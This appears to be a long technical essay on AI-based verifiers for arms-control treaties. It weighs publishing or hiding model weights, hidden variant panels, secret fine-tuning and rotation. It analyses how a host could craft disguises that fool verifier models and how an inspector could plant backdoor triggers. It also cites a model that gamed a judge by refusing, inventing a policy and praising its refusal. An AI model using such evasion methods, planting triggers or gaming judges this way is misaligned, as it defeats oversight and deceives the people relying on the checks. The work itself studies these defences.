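A bank that publishes its rule can predict how applicants will respond and set the bar accordingly. If it hides the rule, applicants aim at their own guesses, and some who deserve a loan fall just short. In a test on about 20,000 real loan requests with simulated applicants, hiding the rule reduced the bank's accuracy by around nine percentage points when each applicant had seen few past decisions, and by about four when each had seen 4,096. Hiding the rule can also help the bank in some cases.

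This is a weaker argument for publishing a verifier than it first appears. Ghalme and colleagues prove that, in their model, hiding the rule can turn an applicant's pass into a fail, but never a fail into a pass. An inspector who cares only about missed violations therefore loses nothing by secrecy. The harm falls on the honest host. If secrecy raised the false-alarm rate by four percentage points, a host making 1,000 compliant submissions a year would face 40 extra false alarms. The inspector could avoid some of these by publishing clear instructions for preparing records, with worked examples, while keeping the weights secret.

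An owner who keeps revising a rule can make more mistakes by hiding it. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models applicants who can't see the current rule and respond to an average of past ones. Applicants who have no way to pass the current rule still disguise themselves to fit an old one, so the owner learns less from each mistake. If the rule were public, they wouldn't bother, and the owner would see them as they are. In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the owner's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how long applicants remember old rules, or by the number of different applicants who can disguise themselves as the same one. With γ at 0.9, the first factor is ten.

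Disclosure can also be partial. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) lets a classifier's owner announce several possible rules and hide which one it will use. Cautious applicants then make an effort only if they can satisfy all of them. In a small artificial test, accuracy was 88.4% with one public rule, 94.5% with two possible rules and 99.2% with three. The result depends on applicants being unwilling to gamble. A state that fears exposure may be less willing to gamble than a loan applicant, but a state desperate enough to cheat might take the risk.

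### What could serve as the small key

For Kerckhoffs's principle to work here, the verifier would need a secret that is small, easy to replace, and able to change the verdict on a crafted submission even when the host knows everything else. One candidate is a random number that the two sides generate after the host has committed to its evidence, so that the host can't steal the number beforehand or change its evidence afterward. The number could determine which parts of a record the verifier reads most closely, or which calculations the host must repeat.

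The two sides would have to generate the number together, because an inspector choosing it alone could pick one with the signature that activates a hidden trigger. An honest host would also learn less from its dry runs, since it could calculate how often a submission would pass but not whether it would pass this time. That is a small loss if compliant records pass on 999 of every 1,000 draws.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. If a disguise passes under 95 draws in 100, keeping the number secret gives the inspector only a 5% chance of catching it. A host with the weights would look for that kind of disguise. The second attack in the deepfake study similarly looked for changes that would work across many random rotations and shifts, and on average it transferred better than the first. A random draw therefore helps only if different draws lead the verifier to make different mistakes.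 The same is true of two larger secrets, a private last stage of training and a random choice among several models.

### Publishing to the host and publishing to the world

The inspector could give the weights to the host alone or to everyone. In a treaty between two states, the host is the party with a reason to craft evidence that fools the verifier, so giving it the weights does most of the harm to the inspector's verdicts. Publishing them to everyone else adds little to that harm, and it brings in testers who, unlike a cheating host, have no reason to hide what they find.

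Publishing the weights to the whole world carries other risks. A model that can recognise forbidden training methods in a million lines of code would be a powerful AI system, and anyone could use a published copy for other purposes. It might also have learned from examples of the methods the treaty bans.

If many states use the same verifier, giving it to one host may amount to giving it to all of them. That host could pass a copy to an ally, and the inspector could not detect the transfer or take the weights back.

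The inspector could instead keep the weights from the host and show them to selected reviewers. ETSI did roughly this with its non-disclosure agreements, and outsiders still found serious flaws. Reviewers picked by the inspector would also do little to reassure a host that fears a planted trigger. Reviewers from neutral states might do more, but the host could try to obtain a copy from any of them.

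## Held-back variants: publishing one model and judging with another

The inspector could also publish one model and judge the host's evidence with a held-back variant, a second model trained for the same task on similar data. An honest host could use the published model to learn what the verifier checks for and to test its records before submitting them. A cheating host could craft a disguise that is certain to fool the published model, but it couldn't be sure that the disguise would also fool the held-back variant, because it doesn't have that model's weights.

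The inspector could have the sealed machine judge each submission with one hidden variant drawn at random, or run several variants and pass the submission only if every one passes it.

### The odds against a hidden panel

A disguise that fools the published model may exploit a weakness that the whole family of models shares, such as a gap in their training data. It may instead exploit a quirk of that one model. Let s be the share of disguises that exploit a shared weakness, and let t be the chance that any other disguise passes a given hidden variant. The host then fools a single hidden variant with probability

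s + (1 − s)t

and a panel of K variants, if their quirks are independent, with probability

s + (1 − s)t<sup>K</sup>

If s is 0.1 and t is 0.5, the host has a 55% chance of fooling one variant, a 33% chance of fooling both of two and about a 16% chance of fooling all of four. The chance never falls below 10%, however many variants the inspector adds, because one disguise in ten fools them all. Drawing a single variant for each record can give similar protection if the violation appears in several records, since a different variant may judge each one.

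An honest host faces more false alarms from the panel than from a single variant. If each variant wrongly fails 0.1% of compliant submissions and their mistakes don't overlap, four variants raise about four false alarms a year in the treaty with 1,000 submissions, compared with about one for a single variant. The chance of more than five in a year rises from 0.06% to about 21%. If the host agreed to tolerate ten, the chance of exceeding the limit would fall to 0.3%, but the ceiling on leaks would rise from 43 bits a year to 78. The inspector could make each variant more lenient, but the variants would then pass more disguises too. A single random draw avoids the extra false alarms, because only one model judges each submission.

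False alarms would be rarer if the four variants tended to fail the same compliant submissions. But variants that share false alarms probably also miss the same violations, which would defeat the purpose of having four.

### How often siblings make the same mistakes

Nobody has measured s and t for a treaty verifier. The closest evidence on ordinary mistakes comes from panels of language models that judge text. Researchers measure the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. In the example above, the correlation between two hidden variants' errors is only 0.09.

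Real judges have much higher correlations. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between judges that differed only in their random training seed. The average was 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, and these models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If the host's chance against one variant stays at 55% but the correlation is 0.37, its chance against four is 32% instead of 16%. With a correlation of 0.56, it is 41%.

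In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) counted the errors that nine models from seven families shared when judging whether one sentence followed from another. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9% of the time. Many of these items were hard enough to divide people too, so the error rates may be higher than they would be on a clearer task.

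Adding more judges helps little. Kohli estimates that the nine judges carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and that the first five supplied 90% of it. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found that 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between judges' errors averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

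Mixing strong and weak models works better. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. But the small models got about a third of the cases wrong. If any member of a panel can fail a submission, many of those errors would become false alarms.

These were all ordinary errors, and a host would be looking for unusual ones. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied optimization against a panel by pretraining five language models that differed only in random seed, then turning each into five reward models. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary data. They disagreed much more when the team selected answers that one reward model scored highly. Reward models built from the same pretrained model as that one also tended to overrate these answers, while those built from the other four rated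 them much lower.

Separate pretraining made the panel harder to exploit, but the gain was modest. On a summarization task, a panel of five separately pretrained models picked summaries that beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a panel with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. Some weaknesses also appeared in every model. An assistant trained to score well with the separately pretrained panel put about half of its answers in list form, compared with about 8% in the examples that people had rated. Summaries grew to about twice their original length.

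Pretraining each variant separately would be the most expensive part of the plan for an inspector. Making all the variants from one base would be much cheaper, but they would then be more likely to share weaknesses.

Training variants with the same teacher model may cause the same problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a language model trained to score well with one small judge model learned tricks that also worked on two stronger judges it had not trained against. It would refuse a request, invent a policy that forbade it, and then praise its own refusal. The tricks carried over when the small judge had learned from the written reasoning of one of the stronger judges, but not when it had learned only from that judge's scores. An inspector who trained every variant to imitate the reasoning of one larger model might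 give them all the same weaknesses.

### Why hardening can make variants easier to fool together

An inspector would probably harden each variant against crafted inputs. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that this can increase transfer. They hardened image models of 36 designs, then measured transfer on a smaller set. They crafted images against four small models and tested those images on eight larger ones, in each combination of hardened and ordinary training. The table gives average accuracy.

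| Model crafted against | Model tested | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened | Hardened | 64% | 13% | 80% |
| Ordinary | Hardened | 64% | 48% | 25% |
| Hardened | Ordinary | 78% | 27% | 66% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78% | 33% | 58% |

If a hardened published model and a hardened hidden variant behaved this way, the host would have about an 80% chance of fooling the variant, compared with 55% in the example. Awad and colleagues suggest that hardened models rely on the same meaningful features, such as the head and legs of an ostrich. A change that disrupts those features in one model would then disrupt them in the others.

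The attack was also unusually strong. It could change each colour value by up to 6.3%, while the models had trained against changes of only 0.8%, so better hardening might reduce the effect. In the table, a hardened judge lost only a quarter of its correct answers when the published model was an ordinary one. An inspector might not keep that advantage in practice, because the host could harden a copy of the published model and craft the attack against that copy.

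### When a random draw helps

A host that knows every variant still can't be sure which one a random draw will pick. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues argued in *Randomization matters* (2020) that a randomized classifier can outperform any fixed one. Their randomized classifier kept 55% accuracy under attack on small photographs, compared with 42% for a standard hardened model. Other researchers later broke their classifier with stronger attacks.

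Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain what went wrong and prove when a draw does help. The broken defence used one fairly robust model 90% of the time and a second model the other 10%, but an attacker could fool the second model every time. Let η<sub>1</sub> and η<sub>2</sub> be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each of two models. Let r be the share on which the attacker can fool either model but has no single change that fools both. A random draw beats the better model only if

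r > |η<sub>1</sub> − η<sub>2</sub>|

The best draw is then a fair coin toss, and the attacker succeeds with probability

(η<sub>1</sub> + η<sub>2</sub> − r) / 2

Suppose the host can fool each of two models on 60% of its violations. If 40% of its violations need a different disguise for each model, choosing the judging model by coin toss cuts the host's success rate to 40%. If only 10% do, the rate falls to 55%, and the coin toss helps the inspector very little.

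In practice, r tends to be small because a disguise that fools one model often fools others. When Dbouk and Shanbhag tested small hardened models, accuracy under attack rose from 42.0% for one model to 45.8% for a random choice among five separately trained models. Training each new model on inputs that fooled the existing mixture raised accuracy to 47.4%. Five models with no shared weaknesses could in principle have cut the error rate under attack from 58% to about 12%, but the best mixture only cut it to 53%. However, these attackers knew all five models, and a host facing hidden variants would know less.

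The theory of applicants who game a rule leads to the same condition. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) prove that the best random mixture is never worse than the best single classifier, partly because a mixture may by definition use one classifier every time. The mixture is strictly better if the best single classifier still makes mistakes and there are two equally good classifiers that applicants can't game with the same change. An applicant must then gamble on one or give up. A host that fears exposure may well give up, but only if it has no disguise that fools both.

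### Opening a random sample

Held-back variants create a new problem for the host, because it can audit the published model thoroughly and still know nothing for certain about the models that will judge it. The inspector could publish a clean model and give a hidden one a trigger that makes it accuse the host.

Random opening would restore part of the host's check.

1. The inspector trains 20 variants, seals them, and gives the host a commitment to each one.
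2. The host chooses 15 at random.
3. The inspector hands over the weights of those 15. The host compares them with the commitments and searches them for tampering.
4. The other five judge the host's submissions, and the sealed machine proves that they match their commitments.

If the inspector has tampered with one variant, the host has a 25% chance (5/20) of missing it. If the inspector has tampered with five, the host misses them all only when it happens to open exactly the 15 clean ones. There are 15,504 ways to choose 15 variants from 20, so the chance of that is 1 in 15,504.

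But if a submission must pass all five sealed variants, an inspector looking for a pretext needs only one tampered variant to fail it, and has a one-in-four chance of getting that variant through. The two states could instead reject a submission only if at least three of the five fail it. The inspector would then need three tampered variants, and all three would get through only 0.9% of the time. However, with s at 0.1 and t at 0.5, this rule would raise the host's chance of passing a disguised violation from 13% to 55%, which is no better for the inspector than using a single variant.

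All these odds assume that the host can recognize tampering in the variants it opens. If it can't, the inspector can tamper with all 20 variants, and opening 15 will reveal nothing. That is a serious possibility, because triggers are especially hard to find in a language model that outputs only a verdict. False alarms would also be a problem. If the search wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, it would flag at least one of 15 clean variants 54% of the time.

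Having 15 sibling variants does give the host another way to find tampering. It can run thousands of its own records through all of them and look for a variant that disagrees with the rest, without having to interpret any weights. This could expose a trigger like the one that failed job 417. But an untampered variant fails about one compliant record in 1,000 by mistake, so a trigger that fires equally rarely would be hard to tell from an ordinary error. And if all 20 variants had the same trigger, it wouldn't make them disagree.

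### Random selection in nuclear verification

The idea comes from warhead inspections, where the roles are reversed and the inspector picks which copy of an instrument to use and which to take apart. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues explain in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that validating one copy amounts to validating the other because the copies are identical.

They also warn that random selection doesn't authenticate anything by itself. It moves the examination to a place where the inspector has more time and better access, and it works only if the inspector can fully validate the copy there and be sure that neither instrument has changed since the selection. In their later paper on joint design, MacArthur and colleagues add that the practical details are not well understood and that the procedure could become cumbersome and expensive.

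One of these conditions is easier to meet with software. Protecting an instrument in a foreign building takes seals and constant care, but a cryptographic commitment reveals any change to a file of weights. The other condition is much harder to meet, because nobody can validate a large language model as fully as a small circuit.

Laboratories often destroy the instruments they examine, and Tolk notes that those instruments never return to use. Opened variants couldn't be used again either, since the host could craft evidence to fool them, so the inspector would have to train 20 models to end up with five usable ones. Tolk also rules out randomly selecting a machine for examination once it has measured a secret object. That restriction protects the host's secrets, so it would matter less here, because the host itself would open the variants.

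*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer design from Sandia that avoids some of the need for sampling. The host supplies the hardware that handles secret measurements, and the inspector supplies the firmware, the built-in program that runs on it. The same division could work for a published AI verifier, but it would suit a held-back variant poorly because the host could try to copy the weights from its own machine.

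The two uses of multiple copies also conflict. Random selection of warhead instruments works only if the instruments are identical, but hidden variants have to differ from the opened ones so that a disguise that fools the opened ones fails against them. The more alike the 20 variants are, the more the host can infer about the other five from opening 15, whether it is checking for tampering or planning to cheat.

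### What the opened variants teach the host

A cheating host can use the opened variants to sort its disguises. It first crafts many that fool the published model, then keeps only those that also pass every opened variant. Disguises that depend on one model's quirks soon drop out, while those that exploit a shared weakness remain. After testing on m opened variants, the share of surviving disguises that exploit a shared weakness is

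s / (s + (1 − s)t<sup>m</sup>)

The table again uses s = 0.1 and t = 0.5. In each row, the inspector trains enough variants to leave five sealed after the host opens its share, and a submission must pass all five.

| Variants the host opens | Chance that one tampered variant escapes | Chance that a surviving disguise passes all five sealed variants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 13% |
| 1 | 83% | 21% |
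| 5 | 50% | 79% |
| 10 | 33% | 99% |
| 15 | 25% | 99.97% |

Opening more variants helps a cheating host faster than it helps an honest one. With five opened, an honest host has only an even chance of opening a single tampered variant, while a cheating host can pass a violation about four times in five. With 15 opened, the hidden panel offers almost no protection. About one disguise in ten survives the sorting, so the host would need to craft only about ten to expect one that works.

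Making shared weaknesses rarer would slow the host down but might not stop it. If only one disguise in 1,000 exploited one, the host would need to craft about 1,000 disguises, which it can do and test in private. A disguise that passed all 15 opened variants would still have a 97% chance of passing the five sealed ones. The method would fail only if the family had no shared weakness that the host could find.

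The formula makes the overly simple assumption that a disguise either fools every variant or has a fixed chance against each. Suppose instead that disguises' pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A disguise that had not been screened would then pass all five sealed variants 17% of the time, and one that had already passed 15 opened variants would do so 76% of the time. This is lower than 99.97%, but still far too high for an inspector to rely on the panel.

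The host can also craft a disguise against all the opened variants at once. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks' success against unseen image models rose with the logarithm of the number of models used to craft them, up to the 64 tested. A host could get some of this benefit by training its own variants, but they might differ from the inspector's in ways it couldn't see. The opened variants are a random sample from the same pool as the sealed ones, so they are the best models the host could practice on.

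The two states could let the host's experts study the opened variants only in a room that both sides control, then erase the files. This would prevent months of private searching. But the experts would need powerful computers and freedom to run their own tests, and the inspector couldn't easily tell a search for triggers from a search for disguises. Limits on computing time would hinder both searches. If the verifier reads text, a phrase that fools every variant might also be short enough for an expert to memorize and take out of the room.

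## Secret final fine-tuning: publishing the base and hiding the last stage

A cheaper plan than training many variants is to publish one base model and keep private only its fine-tuning, the last stage of training. The host could spend months auditing the base, which has already been through nearly all of the training. The sealed machine would run the fine-tuned model, whose weights the host never sees.

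Publishing the base and hiding the final fine-tuning satisfies both sides only if the fine-tuning changes the model enough that disguises crafted against the base stop working, but little enough that a host that has checked the base can trust the result.

### What fine-tuning changes and what it keeps

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples from one task. If θ is the list of published weights, the private model has the weights

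θ + Δ

where Δ is the change the inspector keeps secret. In the cheapest form, the inspector leaves the base alone and trains only a new last layer, which turns the base's internal representation of a submission (a long list of numbers) into a verdict. In full fine-tuning every weight can move, but most move only slightly because the base already works well.

Hiding only the last layer gives very little protection. Let g(x) be the base's representation of a submission x, and let h be the secret last layer, so that the verdict is h(g(x)). Suppose the host disguises a violation x′ until g(x′) equals g(x<sub>0</sub>), where x<sub>0</sub> is an honest record that passes. Then h must pass x′ too, whatever its weights are. The host can find this disguise using only the published base.

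Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, used this strategy on small image models. They chose a target picture and trained a network to alter other pictures slightly, until a public model represented them like the target. The attack also survived full fine-tuning of six public models on a different image collection. Five of the fine-tuned models gave the altered pictures the target's label more than 99% of the time, on average, and the sixth did so 84% of the time. The researchers' explanation is that fine-tuning barely changes the weights of a well-trained base.

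### How well attacks on the base carry over

The largest study of this problem is *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers turned 21 public image models into 352 classifiers for four image collections by retraining either the last layers or every weight and adding one or three new layers on top. They treated each classifier in turn as the private target and attacked it with images crafted against the others built from the same base, which gave about 20,000 comparisons.

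When only the last layers were new, the attacks worked nearly as well as if the attacker had the target's weights. Retraining every weight made the attacks much less effective. They weakened most when the attacker didn't know which of the two methods the target's owner had used, and somewhat less when the attacker didn't know the training data. The number of new layers hardly mattered.

Arakelyan and colleagues also tried an attack that uses only the base. It changes a picture until the base's representation of it is far from that of the original. This attack beat almost all those crafted against fine-tuned substitutes, and worked about as well as one crafted against a substitute made with the target's exact recipe. A host with the published base could therefore start crafting disguises without guessing anything about the private stage.

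How well the attacks transferred depended heavily on the task. Averaged over the 21 bases, they succeeded about 63% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 80% on CIFAR-100, but only 29% on a flower dataset and 47% on a pet dataset. These rates include every wrong answer, even those the classifier would have given without an attack, so they overstate the attacks' effect.

A specialised task therefore seems to help the inspector, but a specialised base may hurt. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) took public models that read electrical signals from the brain and built private classifiers from them to recognise imagined movements, emotions or epileptic seizures, in 40 configurations. The attacker had the public model and 20 labelled examples of each class, and sent no queries to the private classifier. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

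| Public base | Only the last layer retrained | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Three general bases, all tasks | 31.8 | 14.0 |
| The same three, imagined movement only | 37.2 | 19.2 |
| A base built for imagined movement | 45.8 | 54.3 |

Retraining the whole network cut the damage by about half for the general bases but didn't reduce it for the specialised base, although that last result comes from only four configurations. A treaty base would probably be specialised, because the honest host would learn little from a general language model about how the verifier judges a training record. The host would also have far more than 20 labelled examples. In a test on imagined movement, raising the number of examples from 20 to 100 per class increased the average damage from 20 to 30 points.

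### Training the private model against the public base

The inspector also has the published base, so it can craft the same disguises the host can and train the private model to resist them. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) tested this defence on speech recognition, where companies often fine-tune a public model for one language and keep the result private. The paper measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

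Across four models and three languages, ordinary fine-tuning left the private models highly vulnerable to attack. Small changes to the audio, designed using the public base model, raised the average error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. In a separate test in Polish, increasing the fine-tuning data from 30 to 1,000 hours cut the error rate under attack by only four or five percentage points, to about 82%.

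The defence adds these steps to fine-tuning.

1. Take a clean recording and find the small change that most confuses the public base.
2. About half the time, use a change that confuses both the base and the current private model instead.
3. Train the private model to transcribe the altered recording correctly.
4. Penalise the private model if its internal representation of the altered recording differs from the base's representation of the clean one.

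This lowered the average error rate under attack to 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for ordinary hardening. It also reduced accuracy on clean recordings by 2.5 points and, for one of the models, made each pass through the data about 12 times slower. These are modest drawbacks for a state. The method also lets the inspector put the hardening in the private stage and leave the public base as it is, which may be wise because Awad and colleagues found that images crafted against hardened models transfer better to other models.

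The defence is much weaker against an attacker who knows about it. Nafez and colleagues let attackers apply the same procedure to the public base and design recordings to fool the resulting substitute. The table shows averages over the four combinations of model and language in which they tested every kind of attacker.

| What the attacker has | Word error rate of the defended model |
|---|---|
| No attack | 17% |
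| The public base | 26% |
| The base, the defence procedure and other data | 45% |
| The base, the defence procedure and the private training data | 49% |
| The private weights | 58% |

Hiding the final weights makes a 32-point difference in error against an attacker who has only the base model. The difference falls to 13 points if the attacker also knows the fine-tuning procedure, and to nine if the attacker has the data as well. A treaty host would probably know the procedure, since it is unlikely to accept a private training stage without agreeing on what the inspector may do during it.

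### From pictures and sound to a treaty verifier

The effect has the same direction in all three kinds of data, but the percentages don't transfer directly to a treaty verifier. An attacker can slightly change the numbers that make up a picture, brain signal or sound, and can do the same, with more difficulty, to the detector counts in the Chinese warhead scheme. Code and logs don't allow such small changes, so although the argument about a secret last layer also applies to text, the host may find it much harder to write a forbidden program that the base represents like an innocent one.

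The experiments may understate the danger in other ways. The attackers had to keep their changes small, and a host doesn't. Most of the attacks also aimed only to cause some mistake, which is easier than forcing a chosen answer when a model has 100 categories. But if a verifier has two verdicts, any mistake about a violation is a pass. The speech results are harder to apply to a verifier, because a transcript with half its words wrong doesn't correspond to any particular verdict.

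The effect isn't limited to classifiers either. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) reports attacks on public vision models that disrupted captioning, image search and depth estimation. Zhang and colleagues, whose altered pictures fooled commercial models, suggest that such changes act on concepts that models share rather than on one model's exact boundary between answers. If they are right, fine-tuning will block a disguise only if it changes how the verifier represents the evidence. Fine-tuning for a treaty might do that, since a general model has learned little about treaty violations, but nobody has tested it.

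### The private stage as a place to plant a trigger

An inspector that wanted to plant a hidden trigger could easily do it during fine-tuning, and would have no reason to put it in the base, where the host will look. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, planted triggers by inserting a harmless-looking word or phrase into a very small fraction of the fine-tuning examples. According to *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a few tens of poisoned examples can be enough, the number needed hardly grows with model size, and accuracy on ordinary inputs stays high.

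These attackers controlled less than the inspector would. The attacker in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), for example, controls only the fine-tuning data, whereas the inspector would also control the training program and the finished weights. Instead of poisoning the data, the inspector could edit the weights directly, a method that *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) includes in its tests.

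Auditing the base does little to protect the host from an inspector who would plant a trigger only in the private stage. In the earlier example, a clean search of the final weights cut the chance of a planted trigger from 20% to 2.6%. With this inspector, a clean search of the base would leave the chance at 20%. The host also loses its dry run unless it gets a sealed copy of the private model, and a cheating host could use that copy to test its disguises.

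The limit on leaks still holds, so the host's main risk is a false accusation. The inspector also takes a risk, because a small team working in secret is a good target for bribery, and one corrupt engineer could plant a trigger that makes the verifier clear the host.

The two states could show the private weights to a neutral party, who would compare them with the base. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested a detector that starts from such a comparison. The detector caught every malicious case in two sets of tasks for AI agents, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless cases in one set and 100% in the other.

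### Limiting how far the weights may move

The states could instead limit the size of Δ and have the sealed machine check the limit. A natural choice is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune with fewer computing resources. It freezes each large table of weights and adds the product of two thin tables to it. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 adjustable numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in full fine-tuning.

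That still leaves plenty of room for a trigger. *The 'Sure' Trap* describes malicious adapters that keep their trigger even after people share them and merge them with harmless ones. The rule behind job 417 only has to compare two numbers in a record. A limit on the total distance the weights may move has the same weakness, because a direct edit can also be small.

A tight enough limit would rule out a trigger, but it would also make the private model almost identical to the base, so disguises crafted against the base would work on the private model nearly every time.

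### Committing to the private data

The inspector could give the host a commitment to every fine-tuning example and let the host open a random sample. Suppose the inspector has poisoned 50 of 100,000 examples. If the host opens 5% of the examples, it has a 92% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. If it opens 10%, the chance is 99.5%.

The host must also be able to recognise a poisoned example. A compliant record labelled as a violation would look suspicious, but large datasets contain accidental labelling errors too. Raghuram and colleagues also study poisoning in which every label is correct and only the trigger phrase is out of place, and a rule like the one behind job 417 doesn't need an odd phrase at all.

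Disclosing examples also helps a cheating host learn what the private stage contains. In the speech study, an informed attacker could cause an error rate of 45% without the private training data and 49% with it. That increase is fairly small, and disclosing 10% of the data would probably cause a smaller one. The inspector could instead wait until the verifier is retired and then disclose everything, but by then a false accusation would already have done its harm.

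Commitments have a more basic gap, because they don't show that the inspector trained the verifier on the committed dataset and did nothing else.

### Proving that the inspector followed the procedure

A zero-knowledge proof of training can close that gap. *ZKBoost* (2026), which builds such proofs for models made of decision trees, requires that they keep the data and the model secret, that an honest trainer can always produce a valid proof, and that anyone who produces one must know a dataset from which the agreed algorithm yields the model. With such a proof, the host could confirm that the private model came from the published base, the committed data and the agreed program, without seeing Δ.

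*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model, because it is long, often random, and takes far more computation. The survey also describes ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits to the data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can later request other calculations on the committed data and weights, each with its own proof.

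*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects performance figures for earlier systems. One of them, Kaizen, needs 882 seconds to prove a single training step of an image network with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take 102 days, and the network is hundreds of times smaller than a modest language model.

Proofs take much less computation when the trainer adjusts only a LoRA adapter. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers each calculation in a training step, including the update to the weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which also ties the proof to committed data, reports 16.8 seconds per step for a rank-8 adapter and 31.2 seconds for rank 16. Proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about two days at rank 8 and three and a half at rank 16. Combining the 10,000 proofs into one certificate took less than nine minutes on four graphics processors,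 and the final proof for a whole run was about four megabytes. These requirements are practical for a treaty, but they are low because the inspector is restricted to a small Δ, the kind of change that protects it least.

To avoid the computation needed to prove training, Liang and colleagues have the trainer prove the finished model's score on test texts. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor picks the texts. For a 512-token text, making the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times are sums of separate measurements for each type of calculation, so a complete run might be slower. The auditor can check the proof in under half a second.

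A host could use this method to confirm that the private model passes compliant records about as often as the inspector promised. The method would probably not expose a trigger that fires once in 1,000 submissions, and 512 tokens is only about a page of code. Liang and colleagues warn against treating such a certificate as a wider guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

Even a perfect proof of training shows only that the inspector followed the procedure. If the committed data contain 50 poisoned examples, the proof will be valid and the trigger will still work. A proof may also miss the kind of trigger that Goldwasser and colleagues planted by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Their method depends on random starting weights. A public base would already fix most of these, but an adapter has random starting weights of its own.

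### What is left to hide

The two states could close all these gaps together. They would approve a pool of training examples and agree on a fixed training program. The inspector would commit to a secret random number, the host would then announce another, and training would use their sum, which only the inspector would know. A proof would show that the inspector had followed this procedure. The inspector could then plant a trigger only by getting poisoned examples into the pool without the host's experts noticing.

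But the host would know everything about the private stage except one random number, and could train as many close copies of the verifier as it wanted. The attackers in the fourth row of the table were in this position in the speech study, with substitutes that differed from the target only in the random numbers. The benefit of hiding the private weights from them was nine points of error, compared with 32 points against an attacker who had only the base.

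A more extensive secret fine-tuning stage would protect the inspector better. It could use private data, retrain every weight and train the verifier to recognise kinds of disguise the host has never seen. But the base the host audited would then resemble the final verifier only loosely, and proofs for full fine-tuning of a large language model still require far too much computation.

Better cryptography would reduce that expense but not resolve the conflict, because the inspector needs the private model to fail some submissions that the base passes in order to catch disguises crafted against the base. An accusing trigger also makes the private model fail submissions that the base passes. If the base passes the host's honest record and the sealed machine fails it, a host that can't see Δ can't tell whether the cause was an ordinary mistake or a planted trigger.

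## Rotation and delayed publication

A host that can't tell a planted trigger from an ordinary mistake could find out later if the inspector showed it the weights. The inspector could rotate its verifiers, replacing the model at intervals and publishing each one after retiring it. The host could then audit each model fully, though late, and the inspector would reveal only models it no longer uses.

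### Crafting time and time in use

Whether rotation works depends on two times. Let A be the time the host needs to craft a submission that the current verifier wrongly passes, and let U be the time that verifier stays in use. If the host has the weights from the first day, it can fool the verifier for this share of its working life, or never if A is longer than U:

(U − A) / U

If the inspected state needs 30 days to craft evidence that fools the verifier, a verifier that stays in use for a year is open to abuse for 92% of that year, while one that the inspector replaces every 30 days is never open to abuse. If crafting takes two days, even a verifier replaced weekly is open to abuse 71% of the time. Crafting a file may take less than two days, since the printed glasses that fooled face recognition systems took at most a few hours to design on a laptop. A fake warhead would take far longer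 to build, so rotation works better for physical evidence than for files.

An honest host also needs time to audit each new model, and the audit relies on much the same search as an attack. If the inspector replaces published models too quickly for a cheating host to find a disguise, an honest host won't have time to check them either. Rotation therefore makes sense mainly when the weights stay secret while the model is in use. A is then the time the host needs to steal the weights, learn about them from verdicts, or find a disguise in some other way.

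*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, by Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, shows when this kind of change protects a server. The server keeps changing a secret internal arrangement, such as where a program sits in memory, and how much this helps depends on how the attacker works.

| How the attacker works | What frequent changes achieve |
|---|---|
| Uses a weakness that the changes don't affect | Nothing |
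| Guesses the secret by trial and error | At most double the expected time |
| Learns the secret from one probe, then attacks | May help if changes are extremely frequent |
| Learns the secret piece by piece from many probes | Can help a lot |

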